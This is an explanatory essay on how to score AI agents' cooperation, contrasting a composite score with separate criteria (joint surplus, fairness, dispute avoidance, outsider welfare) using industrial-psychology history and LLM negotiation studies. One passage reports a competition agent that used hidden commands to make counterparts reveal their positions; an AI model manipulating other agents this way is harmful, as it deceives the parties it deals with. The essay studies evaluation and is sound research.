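# One composite score or several separate outcomes: how to judge the cooperation of AI agents

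## What a criterion is, and the two ways to use several

An AI agent is a program, today usually built on a large language model, that carries out tasks for a person or a firm. A growing share of these tasks involves dealing with other agents, such as buying from them, sharing a budget with them, or settling terms. Researchers have begun to test how cooperative agents are, often with games from behavioral economics in which a player can help the group by giving up some of its own payoff. The resulting score may or may not predict what the agent does once a firm puts it to work. Industrial psychologists studied the same question about hiring tests for much of the twentieth century, by comparing test scores with an outcome that people care about. Cooperation has several such outcomes, so an evaluator has to decide whether to combine them into one number or keep them separate.

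### A supply contract

Suppose a manufacturer's purchasing agent and a supplier's sales agent agree on a year's supply of valves after two rounds of negotiation. Compared with no deal, the contract is worth $900,000 to the manufacturer and $100,000 to the supplier, or $1 million in total. Both firms keep to the terms all year. But the contract takes up the supplier's whole output, so a smaller company that used to buy the same valves has to stop a production line and loses $300,000.

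Whether this was good cooperation depends on which outcome one looks at. Joint surplus is the total gain of the interacting parties over what each would have had without an agreement, here $1 million. Fairness of the split is how evenly the parties divide that surplus, or how closely the division follows some other stated standard. A ninety-to-ten split is poor by the standard of equal shares, though someone who thinks the party carrying more risk should earn more might accept it. Dispute avoidance is the absence of deadlock, breach, retaliation or appeals to a third party, none of which occurred under this contract. Outsider welfare is the gains and losses an interaction causes for people or agents who are not party to it, here a loss of $300,000.

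The agents could not easily have done better on all four criteria. If the supplier's agent had insisted on half, the talks would have run longer and might have failed. If the two had left some valves for the smaller company, the manufacturer would have had fewer to use and the joint surplus would probably have shrunk.

Some definitions of cooperation consider only the parties to a deal. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026), a study of agents that write their own agreements, describes a view on which agents should cooperate only when both benefit. The valve contract meets this standard because both firms gained. The smaller company suffered what economists call an externality, a harm to someone outside the deal. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a similar case, in which a purchasing agent's order changes a rival's revenue, a manufacturer's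 cash and, if the part is safety-critical, the risk to workers, though none of these people or firms had any say in the order. Automation also multiplies the harm, because an agent that misreads a page keeps placing bad orders until somebody corrects the page or stops the agent, whereas a clerk who made the same mistake would place only one.

Experimental data show a similar conflict between surplus and fairness. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) had nine language models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba bargain over a wholesale contract, with up to ten rounds to agree on a quantity and a payment. When each model bargained with a copy of itself, the three flagship models realized nearly the same share of the largest possible surplus, with 98.2% for GPT-5.2, 98.7% for Qwen3-Max and 99.8% for Gemini-3-Pro. But the buyer's share of the realized surplus was 37.9% for GPT-5.2,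 91.4% for Qwen3-Max and 53.9% for Gemini-3-Pro. An evaluator who measured only surplus would rate the three about equally and miss this difference. Qwen3-Max also took the most rounds of any model, and it fell from near the top to last place once Liang and Xu penalized delay.

These shares are not fixed traits of the models, since the patience that the experimenters wrote into the prompts accounted for 90% of the variation in the split that the design could explain. The experiment had only a buyer and a seller, so it could not have shown a loss like the valve company's.

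### Predictor, criterion and validity coefficient

The predictor is the measure that the evaluator is assessing, here a score for cooperative behavior in games or tests. In hiring, Bechtoldt (1951) allowed any attribute of a person to be a predictor, including how they appear to others, what they can do and what they have done. The criterion is an outcome that people care about, and the evaluator checks the predictor against it. Each of the four outcomes above can serve as a criterion.

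A bad criterion spoils the check however good the test is. SIOP's *Criterion Theory and Development*, a teaching text from the Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology, lists several ways a criterion can go wrong, two of which are immediately relevant to agents. One is deficiency, which means that the criterion omits something pertinent. A criterion for the valve contract that leaves out the smaller company is deficient to anyone who thinks that company's loss counts. The other is contamination, which means that the criterion includes something extraneous. If the person who rates the fairness of an agent's deals already knows the agent's test score, the ratings may drift toward the score and make the test look better than it is.

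The validity coefficient is the correlation between the predictor and a criterion across the agents studied. Suppose an evaluator has 40 agents. She gives each the test, then watches each in many negotiations and averages the results, so that every agent contributes one pair of numbers, a test score *x* and an outcome *y*. She re-expresses both as distances from the average of the 40, in units of standard deviation (the usual measure of spread), multiplies the two distances for each agent, and takes the mean of the products:

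*r* = (1/*n*) Σ *z*ₓ*z*ᵧ

The result lies between −1 and +1. It is easiest to interpret by looking at the 20 agents that scored in the upper half on the test.

- At *r* = 0, about ten of them will also be in the upper half on the outcome, as many as coin tosses would put there.
- At *r* = 0.3, about twelve of them will be, if both measures follow the familiar bell curve. Equivalently, of two agents picked at random, the one with the higher test score has the better outcome about 60% of the time.
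- At *r* = 1, all twenty will be. The 40 points lie on one rising line, and anyone who knows an agent's score can work out its outcome exactly.

A negative coefficient means that agents with higher scores tend to do worse on the outcome.

Single employment tests often do no better than twelve out of twenty, yet employers still find them worth giving because the economic value of a selection method is directly proportional to its validity coefficient (Schmidt and Hunter, 1998). A test with a coefficient of 0.3 brings 30% of the gain that a perfect test would bring, which is a lot for a firm that hires many people. Schmidt and Hunter estimated a coefficient of 0.65 for a test of general mental ability combined with an integrity test. Noise in the scores or the outcomes usually lowers the coefficient, even for a good test, so a result near zero is weak evidence against a test when the evaluator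 has watched each agent in only three negotiations.

### Combine first, or correlate first

With four outcomes for each of the 40 agents, the evaluator can proceed in two ways.

She can combine the outcomes into one overall score for each agent, called a composite criterion. To do this, she puts the outcomes on a common scale, gives each a weight and adds them up, or merges them by some other stated rule. She then correlates the test with the composite and gets one validity coefficient. Bechtoldt wrote in 1951 that the usual practice was to merge the criterion attributes into a single "measure of success", and psychologists went on arguing about this practice for decades.

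Alternatively, she can keep the four outcomes separate as multiple criteria, correlate the test with each, and report four coefficients. Somebody may combine them later, when a decision requires trading surplus against harm to outsiders. If nobody does, whoever uses the results sees all four.

To illustrate with made-up figures how far the two can diverge, suppose that the four outcomes are uncorrelated across the 40 agents and that every composite weights its parts equally.

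| Criterion | Validity coefficient of the same test |
|---|---|
| Joint surplus | 0.50 |
| Fairness of the split | 0.00 |
| Dispute avoidance | 0.30 |
| Outsider welfare | −0.40 |
| Composite of surplus and dispute avoidance | 0.57 |
| Composite of surplus and outsider welfare | 0.07 |
| Composite of all four | 0.20 |

Under these assumptions a composite's coefficient is the sum of the separate coefficients divided by the square root of their number, so the first composite comes to 0.80 / 1.41. An evaluator who chose the first composite would conclude that the test is excellent, while one who chose the second would conclude from the same agents and data that it is useless. The third composite's coefficient of 0.20 looks like a modest success, but a firm that relied on it to pick high scorers would, on average, pick agents that do more damage to third parties, and could not tell this from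 the coefficient.

A composite can still be useful, because a firm that has to choose between two agents eventually needs a single ranking, and four coefficients that point in different directions do not provide one. But a composite fixes the trade-offs between outcomes before anyone has seen how the test relates to each of them.

Real agents show the same divergence. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) reports a competition in which 253 people wrote instructions for negotiating agents. The agents all ran on the small model GPT-4o-mini and met in about 120,000 negotiations. The researchers scored each set of instructions for warmth, meaning roughly friendliness and attention to the other side's needs. Warmer agents reached deals more often and left their counterparts more satisfied, but in the negotiations that ended in a deal, they got less for themselves.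 Whether warmth counts in an agent's favor therefore depends on whether the criterion is avoiding deadlock or winning good terms.

An agent can do well on several outcomes at once. One agent in the competition, instructed to prepare at length before each negotiation, ranked in the 99th percentile for value created, the 93rd for value claimed and the 97th for its counterparts' impression of it. Another used hidden commands to make its counterparts reveal their positions. It claimed the most value of any agent, so it would have ranked first on that outcome alone, but its counterparts' ratings put it in the bottom 4 percent. The organizers' ranking balanced the two outcomes, which lowered the agent's overall standing.

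In *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows*, Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens (2026) put 41 models through six games and then had teams of the same models analyze data and write scientific reports on a shared budget. In one game, Weakest-Link, ten players each choose an effort from 0 to 10, and each earns twice the lowest effort anyone chose, minus their own. If all choose 10, all earn 10, but if one chooses 0 and the rest choose 10, the rest lose 10 each. A model one standard deviation higher on effort in this game wrote reports that scored 0.019 higher on accuracy, 0.039 lower on quality and 0.096 lower on completeness, each on a scale from 0 to 1. Higher effort in the game is therefore a mildly good sign if the criterion is accuracy, but a bad one if the criterion is a plain average of the three scores, which is about 0.04 lower.

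According to the paper's abstract, models that coordinate well in games write better reports on all three outcomes. The paper's results do not support this for Weakest-Link, but they do for another game, in which players draw on a common pool and drawing too much ruins production for everyone. Models that drew more in that game did worse on all three outcomes.

These figures come from a regression that includes all six games and several measures of general ability, so they are not simple validity coefficients, and their individual signs are somewhat doubtful. Two of the games differ only in whether players can pay to punish one another, yet their coefficients for report quality are +0.651 and −0.520. Large coefficients with opposite signs, like these, often appear when two predictors overlap so much that a regression cannot separate their effects.

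### Who has to choose, and for what decision

Evaluators have to decide whether to call a test valid, and for which outcome. They are strongly tempted to say only "valid" because the games are quick to run. Kumar and colleagues needed a median of 1.5 minutes for one sweep of all six games, against 10.4 minutes for a single run of the science task. A firm that screens agents with the games will rarely repeat the slower check, so it relies on the evaluator to have said which outcome the games are valid for.

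Developers choose which version of a model to release and what to change in the next one. A single overall score is little help with the second choice. Austin and Villanova (1992), in *The Criterion Problem*, list feedback to individuals as one use of criteria, alongside testing theories and managing staff, and a developer is in much the same position as an employee who wants to know what to improve. An agent that closes every deal but leaves its counterpart with almost nothing needs a different fix from one that offers fair splits but fails to reach agreement.

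A firm that deploys agents chooses which agent to buy and which role to give it in a negotiation. Its interests may conflict with the evaluator's criteria, since the manufacturer in the valve case has no obvious reason to object to a 90% share, at least until the supplier walks away. But the firm has reason to want the split reported separately. In Liang and Xu's matches between flagship models of different companies, Qwen3-Max kept only 27.3% of the surplus as the seller, and a firm could not have guessed this from the near-perfect surplus figure.

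Regulators decide which agents may trade, under what conditions, and who pays when a deal hurts someone else. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) warns that certifying agents on capability benchmarks would miss whether they cooperate and sustain relationships. Adding a cooperation score to the certificate would address this, but the score would protect the smaller valve company only if the regulator had checked it against the welfare of people outside the deal. Neither party to the contract has much reason to ask for that check.

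## The dispute in industrial psychology and its proposed resolution

Personnel psychology began early in the twentieth century with employers who had expensive problems, such as frequent accidents and workers who kept quitting. According to Gottfredson (1991), in *The Evaluation of Alternative Measures of Job Performance*, the outcomes that mattered were so obvious to these employers that psychologists put their effort into finding tests to predict them. By mid-century they had produced hundreds of validation studies, and it was clear that they had taken far more care over the tests than over the outcomes. They then began to argue about the outcomes, particularly about what to do when a job has several.

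The case for keeping outcomes separate is older than the usual account of the dispute suggests. *An Empirical Investigation of Criterion Development* (Dailey, 1990), a master's thesis that reviews the argument and then tries both approaches on bank tellers, gives that account, in which psychologists at first insisted on a single score and the case for separate outcomes came later.

### Advice from 1926

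In *Procedures in employment psychology*, Bingham and Freyd (1926) told investigators with more than one criterion that "the better procedure" was to correlate the tests with each criterion independently, because a test may predict one sort of accomplishment and not another. They admitted that this meant more work, since the investigator would have to list the abilities each criterion calls for before constructing any tests.

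To show how much care a criterion needs, they cite a study of taxi drivers by a psychologist named Snow, who wanted tests that would reduce accidents and used the accident record as his criterion. Snow found that some accidents came from recklessness (speeding or passing traffic lights), some from carelessness (driving with faulty steering), and some from emotional instability (failing to brake for a car that careens around a corner). A test of steadiness under stress might predict accidents caused by freezing but not those caused by speeding. Even a plain count of accidents is therefore a composite that weights every accident equally.

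*Procedures in employment psychology* also points out that an investigator with several loosely related criteria is more likely to find a high correlation with one of them. Using several criteria can reveal a test that predicts only one outcome well, but each extra comparison also makes it more likely that a high correlation will appear by chance.

Bingham and Freyd allowed an investigator who thought no single criterion adequate to average several into a composite, after adjusting their scales. He could also weight each by how important he judged it to be. After covering the correlations, they explained in *Economic Value of Examinations*, a later part of the same book, how a firm could estimate how much money a test saves it. The firm would work out the cost of the items that had served as criteria, such as labor turnover.

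One handbook cannot show what most psychologists did, but this one was in print 18 years before the best-known statement of the opposite view.

### The case for one score

That statement came from Toops (1944), whom Dailey quotes as requiring "a unitary, general success score" for each person in a study. Toops wanted the score for constructing, combining and validating tests, all of which involve judging which of two versions predicts better. If one version predicts a worker's speed better and the other predicts accuracy better, a psychologist with two criteria can't choose between them until somebody decides how to weigh speed against accuracy.

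Decisions about people raise the same difficulty. *Three Sources of Criterion Variance* (Inn, Hulin and Tucker, 1972) describes an organization that compares each employee's score with a cutoff, then promotes those above it and demotes or fires those below. The organization cannot both promote an employee for her sales and demote her for lateness.

Brogden and Taylor (1950) proposed that the single score should measure the individual's contribution to "the overall efficiency of the organization", in dollars where possible. An accountant would convert units produced, errors and time into money and add up the results. Suppose that in one week a machinist makes 50 more good parts than a colleague, at a profit of $4 each, but also spoils 10 more, at a cost of $12 each. He is worth $200 − $120 = $80 more to the firm. Nobody has to choose how heavily to weight errors against output, because the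 firm's accounts show that a spoiled part costs three times what a good part earns.

Using dollars would also remove two of the biases that Brogden and Taylor had identified in criteria. SIOP's teaching text calls them scale unit bias, which means that a criterion's units are unequal, and criterion distortion, which means combining the elements with the wrong weights. On a supervisor's rating scale, the improvement that takes a worker from 3 to 4 may be much larger than the one that takes him from 8 to 9, whereas a dollar is the same size anywhere on the scale.

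But many outcomes have no price. Nagle (1953) thought this was the main practical obstacle to the dollar criterion, and Inn and colleagues asked how anyone would price the work of a systems analyst or the various activities of an executive. They concluded that putting a dollar value on the less tangible parts of a job would be as complicated as choosing weights. The two tasks may well be the same, since an accountant who guesses that each rude remark by a sales clerk costs the shop $50 is choosing how much weight to give rudeness.

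Nagle called expert judgment "the only defensible method of combining criteria". He argued that an outcome belongs in the criterion to the extent that it is relevant to success in the job, and that since experts have to judge relevance, they have to judge the weights too. He therefore criticized several formulas that set weights by calculation. One weights each outcome by its reliability, meaning how consistently one can measure it, regardless of how much it matters. Another uses the weights that give the highest correlation with the tests. Nagle considered this backwards. An evaluator who may adjust the weights to suit the test can make a poor test look good.

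Dailey notes a gap in Nagle's position, which is that it does not explain how to tell whether the experts are any good.

### The case for keeping outcomes apart

In *Dimensional Problems of Criteria*, Ghiselli (1956) argued that a test's simple correlation with a single criterion is not enough to evaluate it. He wrote that different measures of performance may not depend on the same underlying factors, that a person's performance changes over time, and that two people may be equally good for different reasons and in different ways.

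Inn and colleagues give the example of an employee who receives separate scores for quality and quantity, which a composite weights equally. In her first months she concentrates on quality and scores 5 for it and 1 for quantity, for a total of 6. She then switches to quantity and scores 1 and 5. The total is still 6, so a manager who looks only at the composite will think nothing has changed. The manager also could not distinguish her from a colleague who had concentrated on quantity all along.

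Dunnette (1963) argued that if the outcomes correlate highly, they probably reflect the same thing, and there is little need to weight them because almost any weights would rank people in nearly the same order. If the outcomes are independent, they measure different things and their sum represents none of them. Dunnette called such a sum a "distilled essence" measure. He wanted researchers to summarize how several predictors relate to several criteria instead of trying to isolate one variable and call it performance. Cattell (1957) had made the same complaint with an example from elementary algebra. Ten men with two bottles of beer are not the same as two men with ten bottles, though both add up to twelve.

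In *Criterion Measurement and Personnel Judgments* (1961), Guion described how psychologists develop criteria. A psychologist gets an idea of a problem, forms a fuzzy concept of the ultimate criterion (everything that defines success in a job, which nobody can measure in full), and then looks for data. A composite made this way can only be as complete as the records the psychologist happened to find. In 1965, however, Guion allowed that it was "psychologically sensible" to combine outcomes that correlate highly, because the total still describes one kind of behavior.

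### Schmidt and Kaplan's resolution

The objection to adding up unrelated outcomes is strong if the total is meant to describe what a person is like, but much weaker if it is meant to measure what the person is worth to somebody. A shop that sells umbrellas and sunscreen sells less of one when it sells more of the other. The owner still has good reason to add up the takings, and the total means the same as it would if both sold well together.

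Schmidt and Kaplan (1971), whose article Dailey summarizes at length, used this difference to explain why the two sides kept misunderstanding each other. Those who favored a composite treated the criterion as an economic construct, meaning the employee's overall worth to the organization. Those who favored separate criteria treated it as a behavioral construct, meaning a particular kind of conduct or ability, and adding two unrelated abilities together does not produce another ability.

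The two sides also disagreed about the purpose of validation. Supporters of composites assumed, usually without saying so, that firms validate tests only for practical and economic reasons. Schmidt and Kaplan found none who mentioned better understanding the psychology of the work as a goal. Supporters of separate criteria wanted that understanding, and perhaps valued it as highly as the practical results.

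Schmidt and Kaplan then derived a procedure from each goal. An employer deciding whom to hire needs an estimate of worth, so the psychologist should combine the outcomes into a weighted economic composite, whatever the correlations among them. A psychologist who wants to know why a test works should relate it to each outcome separately, since a composite of speed and accuracy hides which of the two the test predicts. Most applied psychologists have both goals, so they should ideally do both analyses.

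Schmidt and Kaplan also argued for the composite on the grounds that, without one, a manager who receives the separate results still has to weigh them against each other in her head to choose someone. They concluded that the selection program is then only as good as her private weights, so one would have to validate her judgment as well as the test.

For example, a manager might compare two AI agents, A and B. A is one standard deviation better on joint surplus and half a standard deviation worse on outsider welfare, and she picks A. If she is adding up advantages, she must weight outsider welfare less than twice as heavily as surplus. A month later she compares C and D. C is one standard deviation better on surplus and 0.4 worse on outsider welfare, but she picks D. That choice implies that she weights outsider welfare more than two and a half times as heavily as surplus. No single pair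 of weights fits both decisions, and neither she nor anyone else is likely to notice, because she never wrote any weights down.

Inn and colleagues sided with Schmidt and Kaplan on this point. They wrote that separate correlations preserve nearly all the information but are of little use for making a decision. They thought Dunnette's position came close to defending clinical judgment, in which an expert weighs each case in his head, over actuarial judgment, in which a fixed formula combines the same facts. In their view, research comparing the two had already made that position untenable.

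The argument may not apply to the manager in the example, who might refuse any agent that harms outsiders beyond a certain point instead of adding up advantages. Her two choices could then be consistent. That rule is also a value judgment, but it is not a weight. The argument also shows only that someone will choose the weights, not who should. This is a reason to make the person who decides write the weights down, but not a reason for the evaluator to decide for her.

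The need for a composite score is also no reason to withhold the separate results. Anyone who has the validity coefficient for each outcome, the correlations among the outcomes and a set of weights can calculate the coefficient of the weighted sum, but no one can work out the separate coefficients from the composite's coefficient alone. Publishing the separate coefficients and the correlations therefore lets readers calculate the result for whatever weights they choose.

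### Smith's reply

Not everyone agreed that researchers should do both. Guion (1987) reported a reply by the psychologist Patricia Smith, who thought the choice depended on the purpose. She recommended "a rifle for small targets, a cannon for big ones", and a shotgun for people who cannot aim very well. Dailey takes this to mean that an employer who wants a good all-around employee should use a composite, and one with specific needs should keep the criteria separate, though he does not explain the shotgun.

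Bingham and Freyd also expressed this idea in *Procedures in employment psychology*, writing that the choice of a criterion depends on how the investigator will use it. For instance, they recommended the time needed to learn the job where training is expensive, and measures of output where the result depends mainly on the worker's own ability and persistence.

Smith's advice suits an employer who knows what he wants before he measures anything, since he can avoid collecting data on outcomes he does not care about. Following it after the data are collected saves much less, because a second analysis takes almost no extra work. The advice is also hard to follow for an evaluator who publishes a test of AI agents for anyone to use. She cannot know whether a given reader is a developer or a buyer, so Schmidt and Kaplan's recommendation to do both suits her better.

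SIOP gives similar advice for judging a program or a change in an organization. It often prefers several criteria in these cases because they give a fuller picture of the possible effects. It also warns that a predictor may improve outcomes in one part of an organization while doing harm in another.

### Whether good performance is one thing

Guion's concession raises the empirical question of whether people who do well on one outcome generally do well on the others. If they do, a composite describes something real about them, and Dunnette's dilemma is less serious. Psychologists study this with factor analysis, which looks for a small number of underlying dimensions that could account for the correlations among many measures. If a single dimension accounts for much of the variation in all the measures, psychologists call it a general factor.

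Ghiselli believed that job performance had no general factor, even in the simplest tasks. The early evidence mostly supported him. Inn and colleagues cite several studies that suggest three to five factors are needed to account reasonably well for objective performance measures.

Inn and colleagues' own data covered 184 telephone reservation agents at an American airline, with 11 measures for each agent over five months, including revenue per shift, calls answered, the accuracy of computer entries, lateness and hours absent. This was close to an ideal case for finding a single dimension, since the employees all did the same job and the phone system gave each new call to whoever had been waiting longest. Even so, they found more than one dimension in the measures, in the changes over time and in the patterns of individual employees. They did not claim that the particular results would hold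 elsewhere, but they expected that other sets of objective measures might be as complex.

They also warned against treating the largest factor as the only one. If the largest factor accounts for 42% of the variance and the next for 38%, a composite based on the largest alone leaves out a factor that explains nearly as much.

Later research on ratings supported the opposite view. In *Is There a General Factor in Ratings of Job Performance?*, Viswesvaran, Schmidt and Ones (2005) pooled 90 years of studies and concluded that a general factor accounted for 60% of the variance in rated performance. They had corrected for halo, the tendency of a rater's overall impression to influence every separate rating, and for other measurement errors. Halo had inflated the correlations among a single supervisor's ratings by 33% and among a single coworker's by 63%. The result contradicts the airline study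 less directly than it seems to, because only one of the eleven airline measures was a rating and the other ten were counts or records.

There is some reason to doubt that the four outcomes of cooperation are correlated in AI agents. In Vaccaro and colleagues' negotiation competition, warmer agents closed more deals but got less for themselves, and in Liang and Xu's experiment, models with almost the same surplus divided it very differently. A general factor could still appear if more capable models did better at everything. But harm to outsiders depends partly on whether an agent considers people who are not in the conversation, which even a very capable agent may not do.

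Halo can also distort evaluations of AI agents. If an evaluator asks one language model to grade every transcript for fairness, disputes and effects on outsiders, the grades may correlate highly merely because a pleasant tone raised all of them. She can guard against this by using a different grader for each outcome or, better, by taking the outcomes from records of payments and complaints.

### Several principals and no common employer

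The dollar criterion works because all the dollars belong to the same owner. If a saleswoman's promises bring in $10,000 of profit and cost the warehouse $4,000 in overtime, her employer is $6,000 better off. The warehouse manager may be annoyed, but the same firm pays the overtime and receives the profit.

Later writers share this premise. Gottfredson argues that choosing a criterion is ultimately a judgment about how highly the organization values different types of performance. *The Criterion Domain*, a chapter in an open textbook, likewise bases unequal weights on value judgments that come from the organization's goals and from research. *E pluribus unum*, a commentary on whose view of an employee should count, applies the premise even when supervisors disagree. It argues that organizations hire psychologists to benefit the organization, not an individual supervisor, so the criterion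 should be what all the supervisors agree on.

When two AI agents negotiate, each usually has its own principal, the person or firm it acts for, and outsiders may have no agent there. In the previous section's example, the manufacturer's purchasing agent, A, negotiated a valve contract that cut off a smaller company's supply. Suppose that another agent, B, would have left enough valves for the smaller company and agreed on a higher price, so that the manufacturer gained $500,000, the supplier gained $350,000 and the smaller company lost nothing. Whether A or B does better depends on whose gains and losses are counted.

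| Whose dollars count | Agent A | Agent B | Better agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| The manufacturer's | $900,000 | $500,000 | A |
| The supplier's | $100,000 | $350,000 | B |
| The smaller company's | −$300,000 | $0 | B |
| Both parties to the contract | $1,000,000 | $850,000 | A |
| All three firms | $700,000 | $850,000 | B |

Every row is a correct application of Brogden and Taylor's method. Even if the firms agreed on every price, they would still disagree about which agent is better, because Schmidt and Kaplan's economic construct could now mean economic value to any of several parties.

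The last row assumes that a dollar gained by the manufacturer makes up for a dollar lost by the smaller company, so it is not neutral. That assumption holds within a single firm, but between firms it holds only if somebody pays compensation, and nobody does under the contract. The bottom two rows also ignore fairness. Both totals would be unchanged if B's contract had given the whole $850,000 to the manufacturer.

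The old premise does hold in some uses of AI agents, where one owner gains or loses from everything the agents do to each other and can set the weights much as an employer would. A company might run one agent for its purchasing department and another for its factory, and have the two settle delivery dates between them. The teams that Kumar and colleagues studied, which shared a budget and wrote a report together, are similar. A firm that buys a negotiating agent can also reasonably rank the candidates by its own composite, as long as it does not present that ranking as a measure of how cooperative the agents are in general.

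The other premises of the dispute apply fairly well to AI agents, since buyers still need to rank them and developers still need detailed results. The argument about unstated weights becomes more serious, because part of the harm from a buyer's bad weighting of the outcomes falls on suppliers and outsiders who had no part in choosing the agent.

Schmidt and Kaplan's resolution therefore needs a change before an evaluator can use it for agents with different principals. Everyone can share the analysis of separate outcomes, since the correlation between a test score and the supplier's gains is the same for every reader. But each principal whose decision the evaluator wants to inform should have its own composite, with its weights and owner stated. A regulator's composite would be one of these, perhaps with weights on all three firms, and the regulator would have to defend those weights as a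 political choice.

Austin and Villanova had already noted in *The Criterion Problem* that psychologists increasingly recognized that people's views of performance reflect competing values. Within a company, management can settle such a conflict by deciding what the company wants, but the manufacturer, the supplier and the smaller company have no common management to do this.

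## Measuring surplus, fairness, disputes and effects on outsiders

The manufacturer, the supplier and the smaller company may never agree on how to weigh their gains and losses, but they can agree on what those gains and losses were. To help them do so, an evaluator has to express each of the four outcomes as a number. Each number depends on the baseline she chooses, and a different baseline can make a good result look bad.

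### Joint surplus

A party's gain is its payoff minus its baseline, meaning what it would have had without an agreement, and joint surplus is the sum of these gains. Since some situations offer more to gain than others, the evaluator divides this sum by the largest one that any possible agreement would have produced. With *u*ᵢ for party *i*'s payoff and *b*ᵢ for its baseline:

normalized surplus = Σ(*u*ᵢ − *b*ᵢ) / max Σ(*u*ᵢ − *b*ᵢ)

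The result is 1 if the parties found the best possible deal, 0 if they reached no agreement, and negative if they accepted a deal that was worse overall than no deal. Failed negotiations should count as zeros in the average, because otherwise an agent that gives up on every difficult negotiation will look better than one that achieves small gains in them.

The typical error is to divide raw payoffs by their maximum without subtracting the baseline. In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, two copies of a language model cross a board of red and blue squares. Entering a square uses up a chip of its color, and one player starts with all the red chips and the other with all the blue. A player who reaches the goal earns 20 points, plus 5 for each chip left over. The best possible total is 140 on every board, and the study divides each pair's total by 140. When the models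 could make promises but not enforceable contracts, the average score across six models was 0.77.

That figure includes points the players could have earned without each other. On 20 of the 80 boards, both players can reach the goal with their own chips, so their joint baseline is 140. On another 20 neither can, so the baseline is 0, and on the remaining 40 only one can, so it is 70. The average baseline is therefore 70, or 0.50 of the maximum, and the models captured (0.77 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 54% of the surplus available from cooperation. One model, Qwen-3-30B, scored 0.52, which means it captured 4% of the surplus, less than the margin of error.

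Leaving out the baseline does no harm when it is close to zero. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) had ten copies of a model work on tasks that each require four out of a hundred pieces of information. If each agent starts with ten pieces, it has about a 1 in 19,000 chance of already holding the four it needs, so a group that shared nothing would complete almost no tasks.

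In many settings nobody can calculate the maximum, so researchers have to estimate it. Yadav and colleagues did so with a script that requests every missing piece, sends whatever others ask for and submits each task at once. The script completed 204 tasks on average. Groups of Gemini-2.5-Pro reached 79% of that, and groups of OpenAI's o3 reached 17%. A script like this gives only a lower bound on the maximum, because a better strategy might complete more tasks.

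Adding up gains also assumes that one unit means the same for both parties. Money at least has a common unit, but utilities, which are numbers that express what a party prefers and how strongly, do not. Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026), in *More at Stake*, point out that multiplying every payoff in a game by a positive constant leaves all preferences unchanged. Multiplying only one party's payoffs also leaves preferences unchanged, but it can change which deal has the larger total. Suppose deal X gives the buyer 6 and the seller 2, while deal Y gives them 3 and 4. X has the larger total, 8 against 7. If the evaluator doubles the seller's payoffs, the totals become 10 and 11, so Y now has the larger total even though neither party's preferences have changed.

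She can avoid this by using money where the outcome has a price. Where it doesn't, she can express each party's gain as a percentage of the most that party could have gained, but this gives a party with little at stake the same weight as one with a great deal at stake. Either way, she should publish the separate gains so that readers can rescale them.

The evaluator should also wait until the agents have played before she rescales their payoffs. Huynh and colleagues had language models play ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. They multiplied the payoffs by ten different factors between 0.01 and 1,000, which should make no difference. But Grok 4.20's rate of cooperation varied from 27% to 91%, and Claude Haiku 4.5's from 37% to 45%. Rescaling the payoffs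 in the prompt could therefore change the behavior the evaluator wants to measure.

### Fairness of the split

The most common measure of inequality in these studies is the Gini coefficient, which compares the differences between parties with the size of the total. For two parties with gains *g*₁ and *g*₂ it is:

*G* = |*g*₁ − *g*₂| / 2(*g*₁ + *g*₂)

For two parties, the Gini coefficient, *G*, runs from 0 when gains are equal to 0.5 when one party gets everything. It carries the same information as the smaller share, *s*, because *G* = 0.5 − *s*. In the valve contract, the supplier received $100,000 of $1 million, so the smaller share is 0.1 and the Gini is 0.4. The smaller share is probably better to report, since a reader can understand it without knowing the formula.

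The Gini coefficient for *n* parties is the sum of the absolute differences in gain between all ordered pairs, divided by 2*n*² times the average gain. Its maximum is (*n* − 1)/*n*, which is 0.5 for two agents and 0.9 for ten, so raw values are hard to compare across studies with different group sizes. In the board game, pairs of GPT-4.1 agents had a Gini of 0.28, while in Yadav and colleagues' experiment groups of ten GPT-4.1-mini agents had one of 0.443. As fractions of the possible maximum, these are 0.56 and 0.49, so the pairs were more unequal by this measure despite their lower raw value.

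Even the Gini of 0.49 may not reflect how the agents treated each other. The ten agents completed only about twelve tasks in total. If twelve tasks are assigned to ten agents at random, some agents get three and others none, and the Gini averages about 0.44, close to the group's 0.49. Evaluators should calculate this chance level before interpreting any Gini based on small counts.

A simpler test is whether every party beat its baseline (*u*ᵢ > *b*ᵢ). She should run this test first, because the Gini can fail when a party loses. If one party gains 150 and the other loses 50, the formula gives 1.0, which is twice the maximum for two parties when neither loses. If the gains add up to zero, the Gini is undefined because the formula divides by zero.

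The two measures can also disagree completely, depending on whether the Gini is calculated from final payoffs or gains. For example, on some boards the red player can reach the goal alone, but the blue player needs one red chip. If they swap one chip each and both finish with 70 points, the total is the maximum of 140 and the Gini of the final scores is 0. But the red player would have had 70 points without the swap, so the blue player received all 70 points of surplus, and the Gini of the gains is 0.5.

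A similar pattern appeared throughout the experiment. LLaMA Maverick had the highest total of the six models, at 0.97 of the maximum, and the lowest Gini, at 0.05. Without enforceable contracts, however, no model left both players better off than their baselines on any board where only one player could finish alone. One type of enforceable contract raised the weaker player's average reward on these boards by 68% but made no significant difference to the stronger player's, so a firm that owned the stronger agent could reasonably question what it gained.

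All of these measures except the baseline test take equal shares as the standard. There are at least two rivals. Under a contribution standard, each party should receive a share in proportion to what it put in, and under a need standard, the party that is worse off should receive more. Suppose the valve supplier paid 30% of the cost of the machinery that made the contract possible and needs $200,000 to stay in business. If it received $300,000 of the $1 million surplus, the split would be exactly right by contribution, sufficient by need, and $200,000 short by equality. The evaluator can use any of the three if she states the share that each party is owed and measures the distance from it:

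unfairness = |actual share − owed share|

She should choose the standard before she sees the results, and check that her records contain the data it requires. Payoffs alone are often not enough. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (Wei, Ogura and colleagues, 2022) trains agents in Cleanup, a game in which players earn a point for each apple they pick. The apples stop growing unless somebody leaves the orchard to clean a river, and cleaning earns nothing. If each player finished with 100 apples but one had done all the cleaning, the Gini coefficient would be 0, and only a record of who cleaned would show the imbalance.

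### Why equality needs surplus beside it

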